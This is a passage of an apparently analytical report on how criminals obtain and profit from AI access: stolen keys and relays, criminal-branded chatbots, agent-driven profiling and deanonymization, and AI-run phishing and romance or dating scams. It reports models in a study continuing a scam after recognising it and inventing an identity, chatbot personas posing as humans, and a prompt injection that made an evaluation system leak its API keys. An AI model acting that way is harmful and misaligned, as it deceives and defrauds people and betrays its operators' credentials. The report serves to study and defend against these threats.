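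About 95 per cent of the prompts that Sysdig analysed from stolen accounts were role-play, much of it sexual, and had nothing to do with hacking. In another case, a student at a Russian university, where sanctions had cut off normal access, used a stolen account for a final-year project on chatbots. Stolen model access thus had a market before criminals had agents worth running on it, so counts of LLMjacking from that period are a poor measure of AI-assisted hacking.

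The best-documented seller of the period, a network Microsoft named Storm-2139, also served buyers who wanted forbidden content. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes "creators" who built tools for abusing AI services, "providers" who adapted and sold them, and users who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. According to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*, the network got into the services with their customers' credentials, which it had collected from public sources.

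*Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (Schneier, 2025) summarises how the service worked, according to Microsoft's December 2024 lawsuit. Customers paid a fee and sent their requests to a relay, which made them look like ordinary business traffic and attached a stolen key. Microsoft's amended complaint alleges that defendants ran versions of the same open-source relay that Sysdig had seen, with stolen credentials for both Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

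Microsoft seized a website connected to the network under a court order. When the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, some members blamed one another, and others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. The seizure disrupted this group, but the relay software was public, so other sellers could keep using it.

By early 2026, researchers could trace more of the chain from open servers to resold access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes activity recorded on decoy AI servers set up by the authors' employer, the AI-security company Pillar Security. Bots scanned the internet for servers that companies had left open. On average, two to eight hours later, machines linked to a marketplace tested the servers the bots had found. The marketplace advertised access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the official price, accepted cryptocurrency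 and PayPal, and ran on bulletproof hosting, meaning servers whose operator ignores abuse complaints.

Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Not all of them were part of this trade, since by late January 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign that was looking for ways into company networks. The operation relied mainly on models that companies ran themselves without password protection, so it involved less key theft than the Sysdig and Microsoft cases.

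### Where thieves find keys

Anthropic says that fraudulent resellers get most of their stolen access from customers who accidentally left keys in public code, phone apps, websites or chatbots, where criminals constantly search for them.

Offenders also obtain model access through infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and other login data from a computer and are often hidden in pirated games. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined one batch of stolen data, covering 5,871 infected machines, that a seller had given away on Telegram in August 2026 as advertising. Okta found 24 API keys for AI services that still worked, about one for every 245 machines.

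Session tokens were much more common. A session token is data that keeps a user logged in, and a thief who copies it may be able to enter the account without a password or a second login step. The batch held 561 for Anthropic alone, from 404 machines, and 164 had not expired. Okta did not test them, so some may not have worked. A spending cap, a restriction to known internet addresses or a forced logout can make a stolen credential useless.

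Other thieves target the software that developers use to connect to models. In March 2026, one criminal group tampered with a widely used program of this kind. The same group collects AI credentials and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. An attacker may not need an existing AI key. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an intruder who used a developer's leaked token to enter a company's cloud, switched on AI services there and then tried to obtain more graphics processors.

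### Three gains from one key

Anthropic says a thief can resell a stolen AI credential, use it to run their own work at someone else's expense, and hide their involvement, because the provider records the activity as the legitimate owner's.

In several of Anthropic's cases, thieves used stolen keys for their own attacks. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks, and broke into a French retail chain during that time. The lone political hacker worked for a month using only stolen keys, with software that found exposed keys and rotated among them. This mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' owners.

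Offenders can do a lot of damage in a month. But this kind of cover hides them only partly, because the provider can read the requests no matter who sends them, and Anthropic eventually found both operations.

The clearest example of an offender deliberately targeting keys is GTG-50020, Anthropic's label for the Russian-speaking extortionist who wanted the unreleased Claude model. This actor had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, taking about 26 gigabytes of data from one and seeking between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The actor then targeted an AI vendor that ran an automated system for evaluating AI products. The actor planted instructions in material the system would process, which caused it to disclose the credentials it held, including the vendor's working API keys for several AI providers.

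The actor's agents then switched automatically from the actor's own keys to the vendor's, which they used to keep attacking the vendor and to attack unrelated targets. The four-day campaign against about thirty AI companies followed, using similar techniques. In a chain like this, each successful theft pays for further attempts, so the offender's inference bill can fall to zero while the number of attempts rises. Anthropic says all the stolen keys came from customers' systems, not its own.

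### Pooling and resale

Sellers pool accounts, whether fake or stolen, to keep their service running as individual accounts come and go. A relay holds the credentials and gives the customer one address and one key. It forwards each request through an account with allowance left and tries another if the provider has banned that account, so customers may not notice when an account stops working.

Pooling also spreads activity across accounts, so a provider looking for one account making thousands of suspicious requests may instead see hundreds making a few each. The provider also sees the relay's internet address instead of the customer's. Google suggests that providers look for the relays' network traces, which remain useful for longer than any single account.

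The relay software is often free and has legitimate uses, such as letting a company manage several AI suppliers in one place. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers and found that 11 were built on open-source relay software. Fifteen of the 17 belonged to anonymous individuals. Four had closed by the time the paper was finished.

Zhang and colleagues found the addresses of these 17 resellers in the code for 187 academic papers, most of them by researchers in places such as China, where the leading American models are not officially available. Okta also found that Chinese-language offers seemed to outnumber those aimed at English-speaking cybercriminals and to operate on a much larger scale. A criminal who buys from a reseller therefore joins a large grey market of students, programmers and researchers. Their purchases keep the services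 running, and their ordinary requests make the criminal's harder to pick out.

### Criminal-branded chatbots

Some resellers sell mainstream models under criminal brand names and charge extra for them. ThreatDown found that prominent malicious AI tools ran on rented mainstream models, and the first systematic study of the trade had already found similar cases. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and identified 14 malicious AI services. Most of those with a monthly subscription cost between $65 and $199 a month. BadGPT and XXXGPT both ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and two others also used older OpenAI models.

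These services sold instructions for getting round a model's safeguards, or access to a model without any, along with a simple interface and a way to pay anonymously. Demand was modest. WormGPT, the best known, took in a little over $28,000 in two months, or roughly 250 monthly payments at its listed price of €109. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them.

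The business has changed little since. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox, advertised by its seller as a purpose-built model, depended on commercial AI services. The security company Rapid7 found in 2026 that some criminal AI services were useful, but that others were public models repackaged at inflated prices, and that many were short-lived or deceptive. A criminal brand is therefore weak evidence that the seller has a special model, and counting brands will overstate the number of separate AI systems available to criminals.

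### Cheated buyers

A customer who sends a request to a relay cannot easily tell which model answered. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers by comparing their answers with the known response patterns of different models. Eleven failed this identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent when the researchers accessed it directly but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. The identity test is probabilistic and covers three services, so it does not establish how common substitution is across the market. Resellers do have a clear incentive to substitute a cheaper model, because they keep the difference in price.

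A weak substitute model can cause an agent to fail, because the agent may need dozens of correct steps in a row. The offender may then blame the target's defences or their own instructions without suspecting the model.

Other sellers steal their customers' logins to supply later buyers. GTG-50021, the Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group behind the fake Claude service, used its software to install a program that stole customers' Anthropic logins, which it then sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, websites offering discounted access gave visitors fake copies of popular AI coding tools that collected every login on the machine. The malware stayed on the machine, so when a victim reset a stolen key, it could take the new one.

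In a simpler fraud, one vendor offered Okta's researchers a "created" account at the AI video company for $40 in cryptocurrency. Such an account was supposedly safer than a hacked one because there was no legitimate owner to notice its use. The offer was a ruse, and the vendor had been banned from a criminal forum for cheating customers.

The operator of even an honest relay can read everything that passes through it, including the results of an agent's work. A criminal who uses a relay during an intrusion may therefore be showing the operator the victim's name, the route in and any passwords the agent has found. The operator could sell that information or use it before the criminal does. This risk probably matters more to a ransomware group than to someone writing scam emails, and it gives more careful offenders a reason to steal their own keys.

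### What rising prices mean

In September 2026, Google reported that demand for stolen AI accounts had risen sharply. Average marketplace prices for credentials to Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin had more than doubled during the year, according to SecurityBrief US.

Prices may have doubled because bans and better security are making access scarce, but growing demand would raise them too. Okta says official prices have also been rising, which makes stolen access worth more. Bans reduce the number of accounts for sale, but they also make each account less valuable to a buyer who expects to lose it soon. That prices doubled despite this risk suggests that stronger demand is at least part of the cause.

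Resellers' discounts show that cheap inference was still easy to find in the same year that stolen accounts became more expensive. Pillar's marketplace was selling at 40 to 60 per cent off in January, while the services Okta examined in the summer offered 70 to 90 per cent off subscriptions and Poison Claude charged as little as a twentieth of the official token price. These services sell different things, so their discounts do not show a trend. Working accounts with premium features may well be scarce even if ordinary use of a model is easy to buy.

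The increase makes little difference to most offenders. In the earlier worked example, a tenfold cut in the price of inference lowered the break-even value to $13. If a reseller offered that discount and then doubled its price, the break-even value would rise only to $16.

Stolen AI access also holds its value better than most stolen property. Someone who buys an AI key can use it immediately, without the money mule that the buyer of a bank login needs, and a reseller can collect cryptocurrency from willing customers. Keys are therefore more convenient to steal than bank passwords, and more thieves may look for them as long as owners leave them exposed.

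### Who pays

When offenders use free credit, the company that gave it away bears the loss, although running the model costs that company less than the credit's face value. When they use a stolen key, its owner gets the bill. Okta cites three recent cases: nearly $1 million for one organisation, $600,000 in credits for a company that tests AI, and $25,000 for an individual software architect.

The thieves will usually have gained much less than the victim was billed. If they resold the access at a tenth of the official price, a $1 million bill would represent $100,000 in sales. Sysdig points out that thieves who use the access themselves don't face the pressure that makes ordinary developers limit their use.

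When the customer pays for a thief's use, the provider has a weaker financial reason to stop the theft than a bank that must refund its customers. Providers still want to protect their reputation and prevent misuse of their models, and some now detect suspicious use, log the account out and remove the stored payment card. OpenAI and Anthropic also let customers cap what a key can spend. A cap limits both the owner's loss and the key's resale value, but the thief's use still appears to be the owner's, and a thief with enough capped keys can pool them.

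## Reconnaissance by agents: researching people, organisations and stolen data

An offender with access to a model still has to decide whom to attack and what to say to them. When this is done by hand, researching each target takes longer than writing to them. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed the work for four people. Gathering public information took 23 minutes per target on average, and writing a personalised email took another 10. An email can also be reused, and human experts in the same study wrote a single message for a whole group. Facts about one person rarely help with the next.

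*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a choice between depth and breadth, which matches Herley's distinction between targeted and scalable attacks. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) had already estimated that automated research would make targeted phishing take nearly as little time as bulk phishing.

### Profiling people

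A profiling agent starts with a person's name and usually an employer or university. It searches the web and uses facts from the pages it opens to write further searches. It then compiles a profile of the person's work, contacts, interests and habits.

Heiding and colleagues built an early agent of this kind. It usually stopped after two to five sources. They judged 88 per cent of its profiles accurate and useful. Another 8 per cent described the right person but contained little information, and 4 per cent described the wrong person. The participants had supplied their affiliation and field of work, which made them easier to find. Emails based on the profiles drew about as many clicks as the experts' message.

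In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested deeper research on 30 consenting computer scientists. Given only a name and affiliation, their best agent found about 96 facts per person, 93 per cent of them correct when checked manually. Human experts found 15 facts per person in 18 minutes and made no errors. The agent took 21 minutes, but an offender can run many agents at once. Models without web search got almost every fact wrong, so the agent had not simply recalled the profiles from training.

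Because academics leave unusually full public records, Chen and colleagues ran a second test on 30 volunteers with varied occupations, who checked their own profiles. The agent found 68 facts per person, with 92 per cent accuracy. For one volunteer, it combined the places and dates of café and restaurant posts to work out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth.

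The estimate of wealth would be especially useful to an offender choosing whom to attack. In the earlier example, an attempt costing $0.40 was worthwhile if the offender had a sign that was four times as common among good targets as among other people. Spending habits could be such a sign, although one confirmed case does not show how often these estimates are right.

*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) describes a cheaper system that reads only LinkedIn and Facebook. In a test on 14 participants, it took about eight and a half minutes per person, and 98 per cent of the facts it extracted were correct. It did worse when there was a lot to read, and one very full profile accounted for 20 of the 25 facts it missed.

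The system was also much better at collecting facts than at predicting what would appeal to someone. Participants ranked four options tailored to them, and the system guessed their first choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It predicted preferences about communication best and those about personal interests worst. An accurate profile may therefore still produce an unconvincing approach.

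### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People may write things under a pseudonym that they would not say under their own name, so their real identity is valuable to a blackmailer or scammer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could uncover it. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent with web search.

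The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. But these users had not tried to hide their identities, and people who do would probably be harder to find. The agent correctly named between 25 and 52 per cent of the users in two smaller sets from Reddit.

Lermen and colleagues also built a system that compares a known person with a large pool of anonymous accounts. It found the right account for 68 per cent of people when the pool held 1,000 accounts and for 55 per cent when it held 89,000. In both cases, nine in ten of its answers were correct. However, everyone it looked for had an account in the pool, which an offender could not count on. The share of answers that are correct, called precision, depends heavily on this:

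Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have an account in the pool. Of those people, the system matches a share T to the right account and a share M to the wrong one. Of the people with no account in the pool, it still matches a share F to one.

Suppose T is 50 per cent and M and F are both 5 per cent. If everyone has an account in the pool, 91 per cent of the answers are correct. If only one person in ten has one, 50 per cent are correct, even though T, M and F have not changed.

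An offender can recover precision by accepting only the answers with the highest confidence, but will then find fewer people. In a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their method could keep 90 per cent precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, but it would find only about 9 per cent of those matches.

Some models can supply that confidence rating themselves. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used a model to write 822 fictional interviews based on public details of real people, then asked agents to name the person behind each one. The five best set-ups, two of which used open-weight models, named the right person for 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. Across the six set-ups with the most reliable ratings, 18 to 45 per cent of all suggested names were right, but 89 to 97 per cent of the names that the models marked as high-confidence were right. Everyone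 in the test had publicised themselves on Reddit, so the success rates do not apply to the general population.

Agents also reduce the expertise needed. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known attack that identifies people in Netflix's anonymised film ratings. The original attack used a purpose-built program. A general-purpose agent instructed in ordinary language matched 79 per cent of the sparsest records, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the older method.

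### What research and errors cost the offender

The table applies the earlier break-even formula to the costs that four of these studies report. It counts no other expenses and assumes that 1 per cent of attempts succeed.

| Study | What the agent starts with | Cost per person | Break-even value of a target |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Heiding and colleagues | Affiliation and field of work | $0.04, including the email | $4 |
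| Casoria and Romano | LinkedIn and Facebook pages | $0.14–0.18 | $14–18 |
| Chen and colleagues | Name and affiliation | Under $3 | Under $300 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Anonymous posts | $1–4 | $100–400 |

At $15 an hour, 23 minutes of research by hand costs almost $6, which pays off only if the target is worth almost $600. Light research by an agent is therefore cheap enough to use on nearly anyone. A deep profile by an agent costs perhaps half as much as one by a person and contains far more. Most of these figures come from older models, so the same work is probably cheaper now.

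Errors in profiles add little to these costs. In the earlier example, an attempt cost $0.40 and 1 per cent of attempts succeeded, so a target had to be worth $40 for the offender to break even. If one profile in ten describes the wrong person and all of those attempts fail, the success rate falls to 0.9 per cent and the break-even value rises to $44. Heiding and colleagues needed about a minute to check even an email that required no changes. At the earlier rate of $0.25 a minute, checking every email would raise the break-even value to $65, so an offender running a mass campaign would do better to leave the errors in.

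Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument about hallucinations, details that a model invents. If these spoil 10 per cent of attempts, the attacker loses only 10 per cent of the value. This is persuasive when attempts are cheap and failures have no consequences, but less so for an attack on one company, where an invented colleague or project could make an employee suspicious enough to warn everyone else.

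Researchers have rarely measured how often agents invent details in this kind of work. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found more than twenty papers that named hallucination as the main threat to reliability, but only one that measured it in a system built for such work. The rate was 4 per cent, but that system drew on a curated private collection, which is much easier to use reliably than the open web.

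Offenders can ignore many of these errors because other people suffer the consequences. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right person appeared in the search results but the agent gave a different answer. In 82 per cent of them, the agent named a specific wrong person. If a blackmailer acted on such an answer, a stranger would receive the threats.

### Researching organisations and their systems

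In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had asked models to describe the hierarchies of finance, security and human resources departments at large companies, and the companies' relationships with third parties. Attackers could use the answers to write more convincing messages to people with access to money or sensitive data. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer, and asked for photographs of the person using it.

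Google does not say whether these attackers were criminals or how accurate the answers were. Its more detailed cases mostly involve states. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters and had used Gemini to research job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. Another group, which Google could not attribute, used Gemini to look for email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those addresses. This is better evidence that research led to an attack than suspicious prompts alone would be.

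Attackers also look for systems that a company has left reachable from the internet. An agent starts with the company's name or web addresses, runs scanning tools, identifies the software that responds and checks it against known flaws to produce a list of possible ways in. Ordinary scanners already do much of this, but an agent can also interpret each result and choose what to examine next. Google saw a suspected Chinese state-linked actor use two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. One framework kept a lasting record of the systems it had found, and the other checked whether suspected flaws were real.

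Anthropic describes such work more fully, but in a case of espionage. The Chinese-speaking group it calls GTG-10007 ran reconnaissance continuously. The operators chose sectors of interest, and agents then searched a catalogue of internet-connected systems, probed what they found and checked it against known flaws. The agents saved the results, which supplied new targets for the next round. The group targeted foreign government and diplomatic agencies and more than a dozen Chinese companies in this way.

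A separate set of 13 agents downloaded material on a schedule from chosen websites, including public US military pages and social media profiles. Other software summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report.

The scanning loop may suit criminals even better than it suits spies, because a thief can attack whichever company is easiest to enter, while a spy usually needs access to a particular ministry. GTG-50020, the extortionist who attacked the AI companies, ran a similar process for each target. The agents' findings went into a report only after a second test confirmed that they gave working access. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate also appears to have collected flaw reports from HackerOne, a platform where security researchers submit them, to prepare focused attacks.

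The second test matters because models report many flaws that do not exist. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It flagged 54 as vulnerable, but only 19 were, three of them seriously. The model cost $270 to run, or about $14 per vulnerable extension, and the researchers also had to check all 54 by hand. Agents that test their own findings remove much of this labour, although Anthropic gives no error rate or cost for the loops it describes.

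### Reading stolen data

After a large data theft, an offender may have more files than anyone could read. Ransomware groups have usually avoided having to read them by locking everything or threatening to publish it all. A model can instead read the files and pick out passwords, identity numbers and secrets that the owner might pay to protect.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 and found about 300 passwords, with just under 70 per cent precision. A language model found over 600 with more than 95 per cent precision, but cost $60 to $100. The extra passwords would justify the expense if each sold for more than about $0.40. The model did almost as well on a sample of the emails translated into other languages, while the conventional tool missed most passwords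 in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin.

It cost much more to find secrets that depend on context. The researchers gave a stronger model each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Reading all 150 mailboxes this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least about $20 each. The emails have been public for two decades, so the model's training data may have helped it somewhat.

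Other kinds of file gave mixed results:

| Material | What the model found | Errors and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 680 Enron audio recordings | Three clearly incriminating discussions | Up to $15 in total |
| 83,741 scanned pages of government files | 708 real social security numbers | 59 false ones; conventional tools found 142 |
| 1 million images from the public web | 12 with sensitive financial information | 210 flagged; about $0.01 per image |

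The image search cost about $10,000, or more than $800 for each useful picture. A victim's own phone is probably a much richer source. When the researchers searched 540 photographs that one of them had taken, the models found relatives' names and birth dates, home addresses and medical information from an invoice. False alarms are less of a problem in image searches than in profiling because an offender can quickly look through 210 flagged images, though there is no similarly easy way to find what the model missed.

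Criminals already use agents to process stolen data. In many of the thefts by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the operators left the model to find the valuable information. One of these operators combined data from several French breaches into a searchable service. The lone political hacker built a larger version with tens of millions of records, including health identifiers and data from the justice system, and published it so that people could look up members of a political movement by name.

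Carlini and colleagues expect such reading to increase what each victim pays, because the offender can learn what that person or company most wants to protect. Anthropic thinks potential payoffs are largely unchanged. These cases do not show which view is right, because they cover what offenders did with the data but not whether victims paid more as a result.

Even a small increase in each payment would matter to an offender who can collect from only a few victims. In the earlier example, 20 victims a month paid $1,000 each. If reading their data raised each payment by 10 per cent, the offender would take in another $2,000 a month. The reading would cost $400, at $20 per mailbox. By comparison, making every attempt ten times cheaper saved $720.

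## Phishing and scam conversations run by agents

Offenders have to reach a target, win their trust and collect the money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a scam into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. Phishing can be much faster because the offender may need only one click and a login. Both require websites and accounts to send messages from, and most scams also need someone to answer the victim. Agents can now do much of this work, but people usually take over before a large payment.

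### From first contact to payment

Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group, which it calls GTG-20006, had automated most of its phishing. Agents researched and registered web addresses, set up email servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. The human operator mainly stepped in to revise the agents' instructions. Much of this work is the kind of tedious upkeep that people who ran booters complained about.

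The group mostly used device code phishing, which Microsoft (2025) describes in its *Digital Defense Report*. The victim enters a code from the attacker on a genuine login page, which gives the attacker access to the account without a password. The campaign took email from at least eight organisations. Unlike a spy, a criminal would still have to turn this access into money.

A criminal group, very likely based in Cambodia, combined software and staff to run a fake dating agency that OpenAI shut down. The group advertised a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis to Indonesian men interested in things like golf and yachts. The adverts led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, a mixture of automated replies and human workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation.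 A "mentor" then pressed him to complete "tasks", each requiring a larger payment.

Finally, the scammers demanded an invented fee, a step they called the "kill". In one letter, they asked for 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it was closer to $1,200.) They also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing each victim, the worker responsible and the amount they hoped to take.

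Judging by the scammers' own messages, they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI thinks the targeted adverts did much to attract victims, and considers the combination of manual prompting and an automated chatbot unusual. A second group, also probably in Cambodia, posed as law firms that recover money for scam victims, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages.

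Such simple uses were also the norm in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), which covers networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One group wrote an entire WhatsApp conversation between half a dozen supposed investors and translated it from Chinese in a single block, so that anyone who joined the chat would see an active group of traders.

A Chinese app studio that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 ran over 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human, but Claude ran the personas behind about three in four profiles. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. A person writing one message a minute for twelve hours a day would send about 10,000 in two weeks, so sending that many by hand would have taken more than 230 people.

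The studio still recruited gig workers to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, which made the apps seem authentic. Another model suggested three replies for these workers to choose from. Users bought coins to keep chatting, so the studio collected small payments throughout the conversation and did not need a person to close a large sale. The number of messages indicates how far the studio automated conversation, but not how much money its users lost.

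Scams that aim for a victim's savings rely more on people. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship over weeks and then steer the victim to a fake investment platform. They interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff found victims and kept them talking. Senior staff then took over to extract the money, a task that insiders considered too important to automate.

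From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a reply or a translation. Some groups were testing ways for one worker to handle several victims at once, but nobody described an agent that ran the whole scam.

### Clicks and losses

In the best-known trial of automated phishing, now two years old, Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people, recruited around universities, to receive one of four kinds of email. Twelve per cent of recipients clicked on adapted ordinary spam, compared with 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 54 per cent for fully automated emails, and 56 per cent for automated emails that a person could correct.

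With about 25 people in each group, these percentages mean that three people clicked on the spam and thirteen or fourteen on each of the others. The true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 per cent. The participants had also agreed to receive targeted marketing, and the researchers had taken care that the emails would get through spam filters, so strangers would probably click less. On the other hand, 41 participants neither clicked nor claimed their gift card within a week, so some of them may never have seen the email.

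The large difference in this trial was between generic and tailored emails. Emails that experts wrote by hand did as well as the agent's, so the agent's advantage was that it saved labour.

Heiding later worked with Reuters on a phishing test with older people. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes how 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California each received one to three emails written by chatbots. About 11 per cent clicked, and five of the nine emails drew clicks, according to the Reuters article reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). International Finance notes that the test did not measure which chatbot deceives people best. The test also included no emails written by people, so it cannot show whether those would have done worse.

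Eleven per cent is an ordinary result for simulated phishing, which roughly 9 to 20 per cent of people fall for, according to *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026). The nine emails went to 108 people, so they were not individually tailored. This may explain much of the difference from the 54 per cent in the earlier trial.

Two trials from 2026 asked people to judge emails rather than sending them the emails without their knowledge. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants gave 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages with four levels of personalisation, and chose to open the link in 37 per cent of cases. The most personalised messages scored about 8 points higher for convincingness, on a 100-point scale, than the least personalised. The odds that someone would choose to open the link rose by about 28 per cent with each level of personalisation, roughly doubling from the lowest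 to the highest.

Researching a target in depth may not be worth the cost, even if it doubles the success rate. By the earlier figures, a light profile and email cost about $0.04 and a deep profile up to $3. If the deep profile raised the success rate from 1 to 2 per cent, the extra $2.96 would pay off only if the scam took more than $296 from each victim on average.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people each rated three malicious emails and two harmless ones. They found AI-written phishing less suspicious than real phishing emails and, on average, less suspicious than the harmless emails. The real phishing came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reported attacks, so it was an easy standard to beat because someone had already noticed those emails. The comparison with harmless email is more worrying because it suggests that people can no longer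 expect phishing to look suspicious.

None of these studies measured theft. A person who clicks may leave the page without entering anything, and a bank may reverse a payment. The available loss figures come from complaints. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the FBI's 2025 report counted about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, or about $144,000 per complaint. However, people who lose little are less likely to complain, and a mention of AI does not show that the scam would have failed without it.

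### Keeping a conversation going

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could build trust over a week. Twenty-two people chatted on WhatsApp every day with two partners they believed were human. One was a person, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with software that kept summaries of earlier days, delayed replies and restarted the conversation after a silence. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46 per cent of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent (about four).

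Participants also reported trusting the agent more and sent it most of their messages. One described it as a very good listener and another called it "almost addictive".

The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The agent recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, which could account for some of the difference. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The trial makes it plausible that agents could do the trust-building work that occupies most of a scam compound's staff, though installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

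Providers may have trouble spotting this kind of conversation. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them, probably because friendly conversation looks harmless. Anthropic had the same difficulty with the dating apps. The apps' instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed that users were paying to talk to people who did not exist.

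A model may continue with a scam even after its own output identifies it as one. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) had ten current hosted models play an online seller who offers a free item and asks only for a delivery fee. The instructions were ordinary and included nothing meant to bypass safeguards. In 472 of 1,200 simulated conversations, the model's reasoning or messages identified the situation as a scam, and in 133 of those the model still took the buyer's money. Only one kind of buyer stopped the scam, and the most compliant models got past that buyer by inventing an identity.

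The simulation shows what models will do, but not how many real buyers would pay. The delivery fee is only a few dollars, so the scam is profitable only if someone can hold many conversations at very low cost. Agents may matter more for small frauds like this one than for romance-baiting, where one victim's money can cover months of wages.

### Scam calls

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) estimated that an automated voice phishing ("vishing") call costs the attacker $0.39, 72 per cent of it for generating the voice. The cost per successful call was between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how wary the person was, which implies that between a third and just over three-quarters of calls in the experiment succeeded.

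*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) tested agents that also carried out the technical steps, such as moving money through a bank's website, which took 26 actions. Across all the scams, the agents succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and each success cost less than $0.75 on average. The success rate reflects how well the software worked more than how easily people are deceived, because many failures came from misheard usernames and passwords or from complicated websites. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

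Newer work has not settled how people respond. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played listeners the openings of scam calls in human and artificial voices. For ethical reasons, the clips contained no requests, so the study can show whether people recognise an artificial voice but not whether they would do what a scam caller asked.

### The claim that AI makes phishing 50 times more profitable

Microsoft's 2025 report said that 54 per cent of people click on AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12 per cent for standard ones, and that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. An endnote cites a 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues for the profit claim, and the click rates also appear in that trial. None of these figures comes from Microsoft's own records of attacks.

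Microsoft has since repeated the click figure inconsistently. *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) reports a 450 per cent increase, although 4.5 times as many clicks is a 350 per cent increase. The company's web page for the 2025 report describes AI phishing as three times more effective.

The profit figure comes from a model in which each successful attack pays $136. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many phishing clicks lead to a payment, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, which range from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent with a median of 2.35 per cent. The model assumes that each expert email takes 30 minutes of work and each automated one takes one minute. It then subtracts what the offender could have earned in an ordinary job, which is $5.47 an hour at Russian wages.

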